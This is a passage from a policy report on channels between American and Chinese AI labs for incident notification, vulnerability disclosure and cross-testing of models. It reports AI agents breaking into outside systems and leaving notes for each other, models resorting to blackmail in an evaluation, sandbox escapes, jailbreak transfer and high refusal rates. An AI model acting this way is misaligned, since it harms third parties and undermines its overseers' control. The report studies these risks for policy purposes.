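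The case for a channel is clearer if the victim is Chinese. Suppose the agents had broken into ModelScope, Alibaba's model-hosting platform. OpenAI would have found ModelScope credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and needed someone to confirm that same day that they were real and stolen. In the actual incident, Hugging Face's security team did this because OpenAI was a customer and could reach it. With no contact at Alibaba, OpenAI would have strongly suspected a theft but had no quick way to check, while Chinese investigators would have been looking at an attack from an American company's servers.

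### Why labs keep quiet

Admitting a failure hurts a lab immediately, and much of the benefit goes to others. The lab's lawyers will worry first about liability. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to assist its outside counsel, a common American arrangement that can keep investigators' findings out of court. A message to a rival might not have that protection. At publicly traded companies such as Google and Alibaba, lawyers may also insist on a public statement first, because otherwise the rival's employees would hear bad news before the company's shareholders did. Waiting for that statement would delay the message.

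Embarrassment seems to have delayed at least some warnings, although slow investigation may also explain the delays. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that on 28 September OpenAI apologised for its agents' intrusion into Australian government websites and conceded that it should have shared its first findings with the authorities sooner. OpenAI is setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend better notification by the end of the year. It would have been unlikely to warn a Chinese competitor any sooner than it warned Australia, an American ally.

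The fear of propaganda is justified. When OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised businesses in October to prefer Western models for cybersecurity, Global Times responded by citing OpenAI's own disclosures about Hugging Face and Australia. The facts were accurate, and Friar had invited the comparison, but communications departments will have the episode in mind when an engineer wants to send a candid message to a Chinese laboratory.

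Chinese labs have another reason to stay silent. The Trivium China Podcast suggests that only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. A lab whose business model depends on publishing weights could lose it by reporting that one of its models had done serious damage.

These motives affect which incidents a lab will report. Suppose a lab loses 10 units of money and reputation if it admits an incident, 40 if it hides the incident and outsiders find out, and nothing if they don't. The lab then loses less on average by hiding the incident whenever the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. That chance is well above 25 percent for a break-in at a platform with good logs, and far below it for a close call on the lab's own network. Labs will therefore tend to use a voluntary channel to report incidents that would have come out anyway, and will report few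 near misses. OpenAI's conduct loosely fits this pattern, in that its statement of 21 July does not mention the agents' earlier takeover of the software store, which it described in August. There is an innocent explanation for the omission, since OpenAI's security leaders had not yet understood how the events were connected.

### Secrecy, choice and leniency

The bilateral proposal assumes that reporting works best when it is voluntary, confidential and free of punishment, but each of these conditions helps less than it seems to.

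Confidentiality only partly addresses the fear of propaganda. Colville notes that China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities. A Chinese lab may therefore have to pass on a grave warning, but it can promise not to publish the message or use it to win customers. Total secrecy would also defeat the purpose, since the receiver often has to warn somebody else. The form could mark each field as shareable or confidential, so that the receiving desk can share the signs and the advice but keep the sender's name to itself. A go-between could remove the name altogether.

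OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents voluntarily, without any comprehensive federal duty to do so. In July, though, Hugging Face had already gone public and had OpenAI's server name in its evidence, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have not published the safety framework they promised.

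A channel between rivals has to be voluntary at first, because neither government is likely to force its companies to report to foreign ones. Domestic reporting duties can help indirectly. California requires a report within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will require one within 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A lab that has just written such a report can fill in eight fields for a peer with less work, and it has less left to hide.

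Freedom from penalty is the hardest to deliver. Aviation investigators study near misses under a no-blame principle, and under the EU code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a lab can promise only that it will not sue. It cannot bind its government, the victims or the other country's prosecutors. Blanket immunity would also be a mistake, because a careless lab could escape punishment just by reporting what it did. A better rule would stop regulators from using the message as evidence but let them punish what they can prove by other means. The no-blame promise is easier to keep inside a company. The staff who advised on 27 June against stopping the test know best why that advice seemed reasonable, and they will explain it more honestly if their jobs don't depend on the answer.

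### Whether Chinese labs could fill in the form

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. An incident notification would fit into the response phase, and the four severity levels could be matched to those on a shared form.

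However, the guidelines are meant for companies offering a service, and customers never used the model behind most of the July attack. Watching what users type would not reveal agents leaving notes for each other on a research network. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Even good monitoring isn't enough unless someone acts on it, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June shows.

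There is little evidence about what Chinese labs do. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The more recent Concordia count mentioned earlier, five of ten, may reflect progress or a different list of companies. Neither figure measures how well labs monitor their agents, because a lab can monitor them closely and publish nothing. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results.

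Colville finds more evidence in the labs' technical papers, including descriptions of agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and of some that crashed internal systems. Staff at these labs therefore do notice and record misbehaviour. None of the papers describes an agent escaping from a properly secured environment or harming an outside party. This may never have happened, or staff may have missed it or decided not to publish it. Tencent's reply to the accusation about its web-browsing agents in October suggests that at least one Chinese company can trace what its agents did when asked.

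Labs may find it harder to get permission to share an incident report than to gather the logs for it. Z.ai used to publish a list of software weaknesses that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and claimed that all of them were already public. It later took the list down, and now states on its website that future findings will appear in state databases. An engineer at Z.ai could probably fill in most of the eight fields for a similar incident, but it is much less certain that she would be allowed to send them to a lab in San Francisco. The labs could test this with a drill. A Chinese lab would complete the form for an agent failure that it has already described in a paper, and OpenAI would do the same for the July attack. Neither would have to reveal anything new, and both would learn which fields they cannot fill and whose approval they need before sending the form.

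## Sharing vulnerabilities in models and software

Labs can also warn each other about weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. These warnings became more urgent in 2026 because AI models now find software flaws much faster than people can repair them. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws that the company's models had found in open-source software, of which maintainers had patched 629.

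A lab might disclose a weakness in its own model or a rival's, or a flaw its model has found in ordinary software. The times for models in this table are rough estimates.

| What the lab has found | Who can fix it | How long a fix takes | What an early leak costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness in its own model | The lab, but only on servers it controls | Days for a new filter, months for retraining | People can misuse the model until the fix, and old open-weight copies indefinitely |
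| A weakness in a rival's model | The rival | The same, plus the time to reach and convince the right person | The same, and the rival may suspect sabotage |
| A flaw in ordinary software | The maintainers, then every user who installs the update | Often two weeks for a serious flaw, sometimes many months | Attackers can break into unpatched machines in both countries |

The best-known weakness in a model is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model ignore its safeguards. A lab has reason to tell rivals about a jailbreak in its own model, because they can check whether theirs fail the same way. Under the American developers' sharing agreement, a lab that receives such a report may use it to build safety tests and train its own models against known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum wants to extend the agreement to more frontier companies.

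American labs can report weaknesses in a rival's model more easily than Chinese labs can. OpenAI can download Alibaba's Qwen, test it on its own machines and email Alibaba the result. Claude, Anthropic's model, is officially unavailable in China, although ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes Chinese programmers as fans of its coding tool. A Chinese lab that reported a jailbreak in Claude would be admitting that its staff had used the model, while Washington is accusing Chinese labs of distilling American models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) thanks researchers who report flaws in good faith, but a Chinese lab would probably also want a promise that Anthropic won't use the report as evidence against the lab.

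### How software companies do it

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, security researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw, give it time to write a fix and then publish. The deadline pressures makers who would otherwise leave the flaw unfixed. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies the same principle to flaws that its staff or AI agents find in other people's software. Anthropic's policy sets exact time limits, which will be shorter for reports sent from 1 January 2027.

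| Step | What happens | Limit in 2026 | Limit from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder sends the details to the maker, with a suggested fix if possible | None | None |
| Confirmation | The maker reproduces the flaw; if it stays silent, the finder asks an outside coordinator for help | 30 days | 15 days |
| Fix and deadline | The maker releases a patch, or the finder publishes without one | 90 days | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others |
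| Full publication | The finder releases the technical details after users have had time to update | 45 days after the patch | 30 days after the patch |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a much shorter limit of seven days for critical flaws that attackers are already using. It also allows a maker who is close to a fix another 14 days on request.

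The procedure worked for a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's model found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which could have let an attacker impersonate a bank. By late May the library had a patch, but Anthropic was still withholding the technical details, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). A critical flaw matching that description now appears on the public list.

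Anthropic has not always met its deadlines. The security company VulnCheck pointed out in June that ten findings were still unpublished after 90 days. In November Anthropic still had not published some overdue reports of serious flaws, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days.

The new disclosure deadlines are shorter because vulnerabilities no longer stay secret as long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, as models improve, the company increasingly sees different finders discover the same flaw. A post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) warns that maintainers now use chatbots to write fixes, and if the chatbot's operator trains on those conversations, a later user might extract the same flaw from the model. Both arguments apply between the two countries, since an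 American lab cannot assume that a flaw its model found will still be unknown in China three months later.

### Why models are harder to fix

A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, which the maker can change and test. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and a lab can rarely identify the ones that make a jailbreak possible. It can add a filter or retrain the model, but a slightly different input may still work. The fix is also harder to confirm, because the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. When a lab reports a jailbreak as fixed, it often means only that the jailbreak now succeeds less frequently.

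Distributing a fix is easier for a closed model than for ordinary software, because the lab updates its own servers and every customer has the new version at once. With open weights, old copies stay in use, so publishing a jailbreak after 30 or 90 days would show criminals how to exploit a model that nobody can patch. But withholding everything would leave the developers of the many models derived from Qwen unaware of the flaws they have inherited. A lab could publicly name the affected version and the type of harm, and give the working jailbreak only to developers who will test their models against it.

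Some weaknesses carry over from one model to another. In 2023, Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues found that inputs they had developed on open-weight models also got past the safeguards of several companies' closed models, though they worked often on some and rarely on others. The experiment is three years old, so its success rates don't apply to today's models. The American sharing agreement suggests indirectly that developers still expect some overlap, since a company would gain little from learning about a jailbreak that worked only on a competitor's model.

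If a weakness affects several models, reporting it privately to only one lab leaves the others exposed, and attackers can learn from that lab's public fix what to try elsewhere. Anthropic faces a similar problem with software flaws that follow a pattern across many projects, and under its policy it tries to warn all the affected maintainers before publishing. Applying that principle to a jailbreak would mean warning DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as OpenAI and Google, provided their models have the weakness.

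Telling more labs also increases the risk of a leak. If each lab has a 2 percent chance of leaking the details before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with five labs and about 18 percent with ten. The sender can limit the damage by first describing the harmful behaviour and asking whether the other lab has seen it, then sharing the working input once someone there is ready to test it.

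### China's 2021 rules

A Chinese lab that receives or sends such a warning has to consider the rules on security vulnerabilities in network products. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued them jointly (Duan and Xie of the law firm Han Kun, 2021). The rules took effect on 1 September 2021, and *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists them as current law (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

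China's vulnerability disclosure rules require a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* lists this requirement among the controversial parts. Article 9 forbids people to give details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone overseas except the product's maker, according to The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*.

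Commentators disagree about who has to make the two-day report. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, reads the rules as binding anyone in China who finds a flaw. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, places the duty on the product's provider. The article quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* only "encourages" other organisations and individuals to report what they find. The narrower reading is probably right, because Mok and HackerOne follow the wording of the articles more closely.

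A Chinese lab may feel obliged to tell the ministry anyway. In late 2021 Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Reuters reported in December that the industry ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for failing to report the flaw promptly to the authorities.

A Chinese lab may tell an American lab about an undisclosed flaw only if the American lab provides the affected product. DeepSeek may therefore tell OpenAI about a hole in OpenAI's own software. If DeepSeek finds a hole in the software store that OpenAI's agents exploited before the Hugging Face attack, it may tell JFrog, which makes the store, but not OpenAI, which only uses it. OpenAI would have to wait for JFrog's patch or announcement, even if its agents were testing the same hole at the time.

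If the flaw is in DeepSeek's own product, the company has two days to tell the ministry and is not allowed to give OpenAI the private details. According to Mok's summary, the rules also oblige providers to help users take precautions, so an American company that uses the product might at least learn how to protect itself. The rules predate ChatGPT, and it is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a "network product", so a cautious Chinese lab will ask the ministry before it sends one abroad.

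Chinese engineers who work at American labs may also hesitate. Experts told Dark Reading that the rules could discourage research even by Chinese citizens living overseas (*China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers*, 2021).

An American lab that reports a flaw to Alibaba should assume that the Chinese state will have it within two days, and Alibaba cannot promise otherwise. If Alibaba needs two weeks to write a patch, officials will have known about the flaw for 12 days before any user can install the fix. If Alibaba misses Anthropic's new 30-day deadline, officials will have known for 28 days before publication. The same may happen with an open-source project based elsewhere if one of its maintainers works for a Chinese company that ships the code in its own products. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws for their own use, but no general American law makes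 a company hand over every flaw in its products within two days.

### Who heard about the flaws Mythos found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model can find zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. The organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia.

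The project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, but none was Chinese. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adds that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government also restricted foreign access under its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a dialogue between governments but would leave Chinese access to American models off the agenda, because the idea is, in the analyst Paul Triolo's words, "politically radioactive" in the United States.

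A Chinese maintainer needs only the report about a flaw, though, not the model that found it. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Its dashboard lists some of the projects, such as Linux, OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL, but not the recipients' nationalities or employers. Chinese engineers contribute to many large projects, so some may well have received a report, but there is no public confirmation that a Chinese firm or maintainer did.

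Chinese organisations might also have heard from a Glasswing partner. The original terms kept findings inside the programme, but in May Anthropic let partners share them with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, as Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the American, British, Australian and European financial authorities that were following the findings, and unnamed "several Asian regulators". Chinese users benefit in any case when they install a partner's patches. In its May update, Anthropic said the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual.

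Repairs have lagged far behind discovery. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws, or 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026). By November they had patched 12 percent of a much larger number of reported flaws. Anthropic, as quoted on the blog skybrian, put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average probably covers only the flaws already patched, which were then 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

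Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used download tool curl, has said that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing and that the model had found one minor flaw in his project (Root.cz, *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*). But outside security firms that Anthropic engaged had checked 6,376 findings by November and judged 94 percent of them real. Curl may have had fewer flaws left to find. Anthropic says the version released on 10 November is even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

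The checking has also left Anthropic with a list of unreported flaws. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers after the firms' review. Some of the rest duplicate known flaws or don't need fixing, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the others. Anyone who stole the list would learn of many unpatched flaws in software that both countries use.

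Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding to prove that it hasn't altered the record. Two labs could compare fingerprints to match stolen credentials, but not to match flaws, because they would describe the same flaw in different words and get different fingerprints.

Chinese companies have responded by building their own tools. In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, presented a system he called China's version of Mythos. He compared the American model to a "cyber nuclear weapon" (Shen, *Mutually assured disruption?*, 2026) and warned of "one-way transparency" if only Americans could scan the world's software (NDTV Profit, *China Has The Answer To Mythos?*, 2026). His company claimed its tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had verified 105. Reuters could not confirm either number.

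### Would sharing arm state hackers?

An American lab that tells a Chinese company about a flaw may be helping Chinese spies. Research by the security company Recorded Future, cited in The Strategist, found that the Chinese government very likely evaluates the flaws it learns about for use in espionage. Under the two-day rule, officials can receive the details while every user is still exposed.

Recent attacks suggest that hackers linked to China often don't need such help. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) describes a group that exploited a flaw in VMware's server software early in the year, before its maker disclosed and fixed it in July. The article also describes an attacker who used AI and a set of flaws, including a Linux flaw public since May, to take over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Security companies attributed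 both campaigns to China-linked groups, but such attributions can be wrong.

Old flaws remain useful to attackers because many people install updates late or never. The network equipment maker Zyxel fixed a flaw in its switches in June. Around 17 August, a Chinese-speaking attacker used it to steal data from 996 unpatched devices in 48 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Attacker compromised nearly 1000 Zyxel switches since August (CVE-2026-7273)* (2026). More than half of the devices still had their factory passwords. The attacker would have learned nothing new from a private warning between labs.

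The usual reply to the espionage objection is that both countries run the same software, so a Chinese agency that conceals a flaw in Linux leaves Chinese banks and hospitals exposed as well as American ones. This is a good argument for reporting flaws in Linux, but it doesn't apply to every product. Some products have nearly all their users in one country, and a government is more likely to exploit a flaw that puts few of its own citizens at risk. A state can also quietly protect its own important systems while it attacks others.

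Whether reporting a flaw is safer than staying silent can depend on how quickly users update, as an invented example shows. An American lab finds a flaw in a Chinese product that people in both countries use. If the lab says nothing, the flaw stays open for a year, and there is a 20 percent chance that state hackers know about it the whole time, so on average they can use it for 73 days. If the lab reports the flaw, the hackers learn about it on day two and the maker releases a patch on day 14. They can then attack for 12 days, plus however long users take to update. Reporting is safer as long as users update within 61 days of the patch. The Zyxel attack came between 48 and 77 days after the fix, when nearly a thousand devices were still vulnerable.

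The 20 percent is the least well-supported number in the example, and it is probably rising. If Chinese tools find even a fraction of what 360 claims, a lab protects less by keeping a flaw secret and gives away less by reporting it. For flaws in open-source software that both countries depend on, the case for telling the maintainers is already strong, wherever they live. A lab can make the report safer by attaching a working patch, which shortens the time when officials know about the flaw but users cannot fix it. The case is weaker for equipment that owners rarely update, and weaker still for a jailbreak in published weights, because the old copies will never get a fix.

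## Testing each other's models

The argument for reciprocal testing is that a lab can only report the weaknesses it has found, and a rival's testers look in places that its own testers tend to overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and government testers examine foreign models without asking their developers, but no American and Chinese labs are known to have tested each other's models by agreement.

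### Five ways to run a test

The designs below run from the least revealing to the most.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare published results | Reports the labs have already written | A list of gaps and differences | A lab publishes only the tests that flatter it |
| Run an agreed test set on one's own model | Shared questions and rules for running them | Scores, perhaps with logs | A lab trains on the questions or tests half-heartedly |
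| Test the rival's public model | Ordinary access, perhaps with some filters off | Transcripts and scores | The developer serves the tester a tamer model; the tester keeps the answers for training |
| Test an unreleased model through restricted access | Early access under a contract | Private findings before release | The developer supplies an older version; the tester passes on what it learns about the launch |
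| Let a third party test on guarded machines | Encrypted weights from one lab, encrypted questions from the other | Only the scores both agreed on | A lab loads the wrong model, or someone corrupts the host |

The guarded machine comes last because it requires a lab to send its most valuable property, the model's weights, off-site. If the machine works, though, the rival lab sees only the scores.

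Labs can compare published results without a contract and with little contact, but they measure different things. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most testing still happens inside the companies, using their own methods. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Two labs could both report that their models refuse 99 percent of harmful requests, even if one of the models complies when the user rephrases the request for the fifth time. By Concordia AI's count, half of the leading Chinese developers have published no recent results.

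Even when the labs agree on the questions, each has an incentive to score low on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon, unlike on an ordinary benchmark. The easiest way to score low is to stop trying early, so the rules have to specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how much time it has. The labs can also withhold half the questions until the day of the test so that nobody trains on them. Each lab sends a digital fingerprint of its own logs before it sees the other's scores, and a few spot checks afterwards show whether the logs match the fingerprint.

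A lab that tests a rival's public model has to take less on trust, because it chooses the questions and sees the answers. The developer could still recognise the tester's account and serve it a more cautious version of the model, so a careful tester repeats some questions from an account the developer doesn't recognise. If the model's weights are open, the developer can't do this, because the tester runs the model on its own machines.

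OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so none of these designs would have let an outsider examine it. To test an unreleased model, an outsider needs restricted access to it. The tester might work in a locked room at the developer's office or through an account that limits the number of questions, and would report privately before launch, while the developer can still make changes. The developer reveals a lot to the tester, including how far ahead it is.

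A guarded machine is meant to give the tester this access without the exposure. The lab loads its encrypted weights, and the tester loads its encrypted questions. Special hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running, and both sides check it before releasing their keys. The machine decrypts everything inside a protected area, runs the test, outputs the scores and erases the rest. The signed statement can't prove that the weights belong to the model the lab sells, so the lab should register a fingerprint of them and let someone check it again at launch. A frontier model also runs on many linked chips, each of which needs the same protection. The method is still young. NIST, the American standards agency, lists a research agreement between its AI testing centre and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data its owner doesn't want to hand over. American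 and Chinese labs would still have to find a neutral go-between to host such a machine.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned in 2025

In the best-documented precedent, two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their in-house tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the interface available to any paying developer (the API), and each relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside the model. They showed each other the results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

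In its largest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in long, strange conversations, about 1,000 with 32 turns and another 250 with 80 turns. A second Claude model scored the transcripts, almost always without knowing which company's model it was judging. No model from either company was badly misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when their instructions encouraged them to be permissive. A direct request was usually enough. In a separate invented scenario that gave models a motive for blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent.

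In one of OpenAI's tests, both Claude models and o3 kept a hidden password secret in every trial. OpenAI also found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions designed to provoke invented facts, which avoids errors but makes a model less useful.

A Chinese and an American lab can learn more from the problems with the testing methods than from the scores. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6 percent of transcripts, often because they wrote that they would use a tool and then didn't. Anthropic had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with the tools, and it could not see the models' private reasoning. OpenAI replayed to Claude hostile conversations that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models. Neither company claimed to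 have ranked the models fairly. Two labs that also work in different languages should expect more of these problems, and should probably spend their first round of testing finding them.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 in early August, so five of the six tested models had successors by the time the results were published. The exercise did not affect any decision to release a model, because customers were already using all six.

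The companies drew somewhat different lessons. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought shared tools and standards would make them easier to repeat. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They preferred to publish the test materials for anyone to use, an approach that is also open to Chinese labs and requires no contract with them.

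### The agreement of 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to agreeing on a more formal arrangement. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean account of the report, their lawyers worked earlier in the year on a legally binding contract. Each company would have used the other's API to look for weaknesses and hidden risks, and neither would have kept the other's data. AzerNews' *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the terms excluded unreleased models.

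It is unclear what became of the contract. The Information's source did not know whether the companies had completed it before OpenAI's agents started breaking into other people's systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as ongoing, while *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a podcast's claim that the deal was abandoned "for unknown reasons". Both accounts rely on the same report, and both companies declined to comment. It is safe to conclude only that the companies negotiated in detail and have not announced a signed contract.

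Ehsan offers two explanations for why such a deal might fail, though no one involved has confirmed either. The first is that a tester with access to a model can collect material for distillation. The second is liability, because a rival's written warning becomes evidence against a lab that releases the model anyway. Elon Musk proposed at a conference on 15 September that rival labs review each other's models before release, and said that the liability for releasing a model after such a warning "would be enormous". He meant this as a reason the system would work, but a company lawyer could see it as a reason not to take part. Competition law is another worry. SBS reports that paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit on 20 September, after the heads of several labs had agreed in public that the industry should slow down.

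American labs have since turned to outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the four firms' staff can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether some unreleased models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it. This is far more than the API access that OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, were willing to give each other. It seems unlikely that either company would offer Alibaba more than that API access.

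A Chinese lab could still read what the evaluators publish, but it would not know what had been left out. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who has read the source code knows a great deal. A contract could let the lab being evaluated remove only listed kinds of detail, and require the evaluator to state how many passages that lab removed.

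### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have more practice at joint testing than companies do. An international network of AI safety institutes started work in November 2024, when its American, British and Singaporean members held a trial exercise to test Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result. Singapore later led an exercise on safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin. These exercises avoided the most sensitive questions, and the network could use open-weight models, so no company had to give special access.

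China was not a founding member of the network. As of June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment saw no sign that the country's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was set up to test frontier models independently. But the association is made up of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does test models. An invitation to a joint exercise would be of little use unless it reached that laboratory.

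### Tests without consent

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, and the US government regularly does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published evaluations of several Chinese models.

| Model | Date of test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, including R1-0528 | 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
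| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with an American model about six months older; in cyberattack skills, with one about four months older |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts |

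In the first and harshest evaluation, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship might pose risks to American national security. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in Foreign Affairs in April 2026, cites the government's finding that standard jailbreaks got harmful answers 94 percent of the time from DeepSeek's R1-0528 and 8 percent of the time from comparable American models. DeepSeek could have used that finding to improve its next model.

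Later evaluations describe Chinese models as catching up. CAISI said Kimi K2 Thinking showed growing depth in China's AI industry, and CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found a smaller gap by matching the model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and, for cyber capabilities, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The two gaps concern different developers, so they don't necessarily show a trend.

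The test of Kimi K3 is the most relevant to a channel because of its timing. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the British and American institutes tested it together between those dates. TechInformed describes a deliberately vulnerable simulated network and a 32-step route through it. K3 completed the route once in ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it a first foothold. With so few attempts, the institutes could easily have reported that it never succeeded. If K3's true success rate is 10 percent, all ten attempts will fail about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

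During those 11 days, Moonshot could still have delayed the weights or trained the model further, which it could not do after publication. The Decoder quotes the British institute's warning that open models' growing cyber skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An American tester gains little from an agreement to examine Chinese weights it can already download, but it would gain a lot from a few weeks with the model before release. Moonshot would also gain a lot if the tester told it privately what was wrong. A sensible trade would give the Chinese lab test methods, or access to an American model, in return for that time.

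The existing evaluations have not encouraged such a trade. There is little public evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot received the findings, but each side had started to treat the other's test results as part of the political dispute. In Washington, White House officials accused Moonshot of distillation in the same weeks, and The Decoder reported that the cyber results lent support to the accusation. In China, the national vulnerability database announced what it described as a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. A commentary from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) discusses this alongside the security reviews that American officials were considering for Chinese models, and warns that the pattern could become a cycle of escalation.

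The Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation of July 2025 was better received. It covered 18 models, including American ones, in seven areas of risk. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* reports that the laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs that several would deceive strategically. The article calls it a welcome development that these results matched the findings of leading American developers. The laboratory measured models from both countries against the same thresholds and found that none crossed its red lines. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, but it is a US government agency and it described a rival country's models as a security risk.

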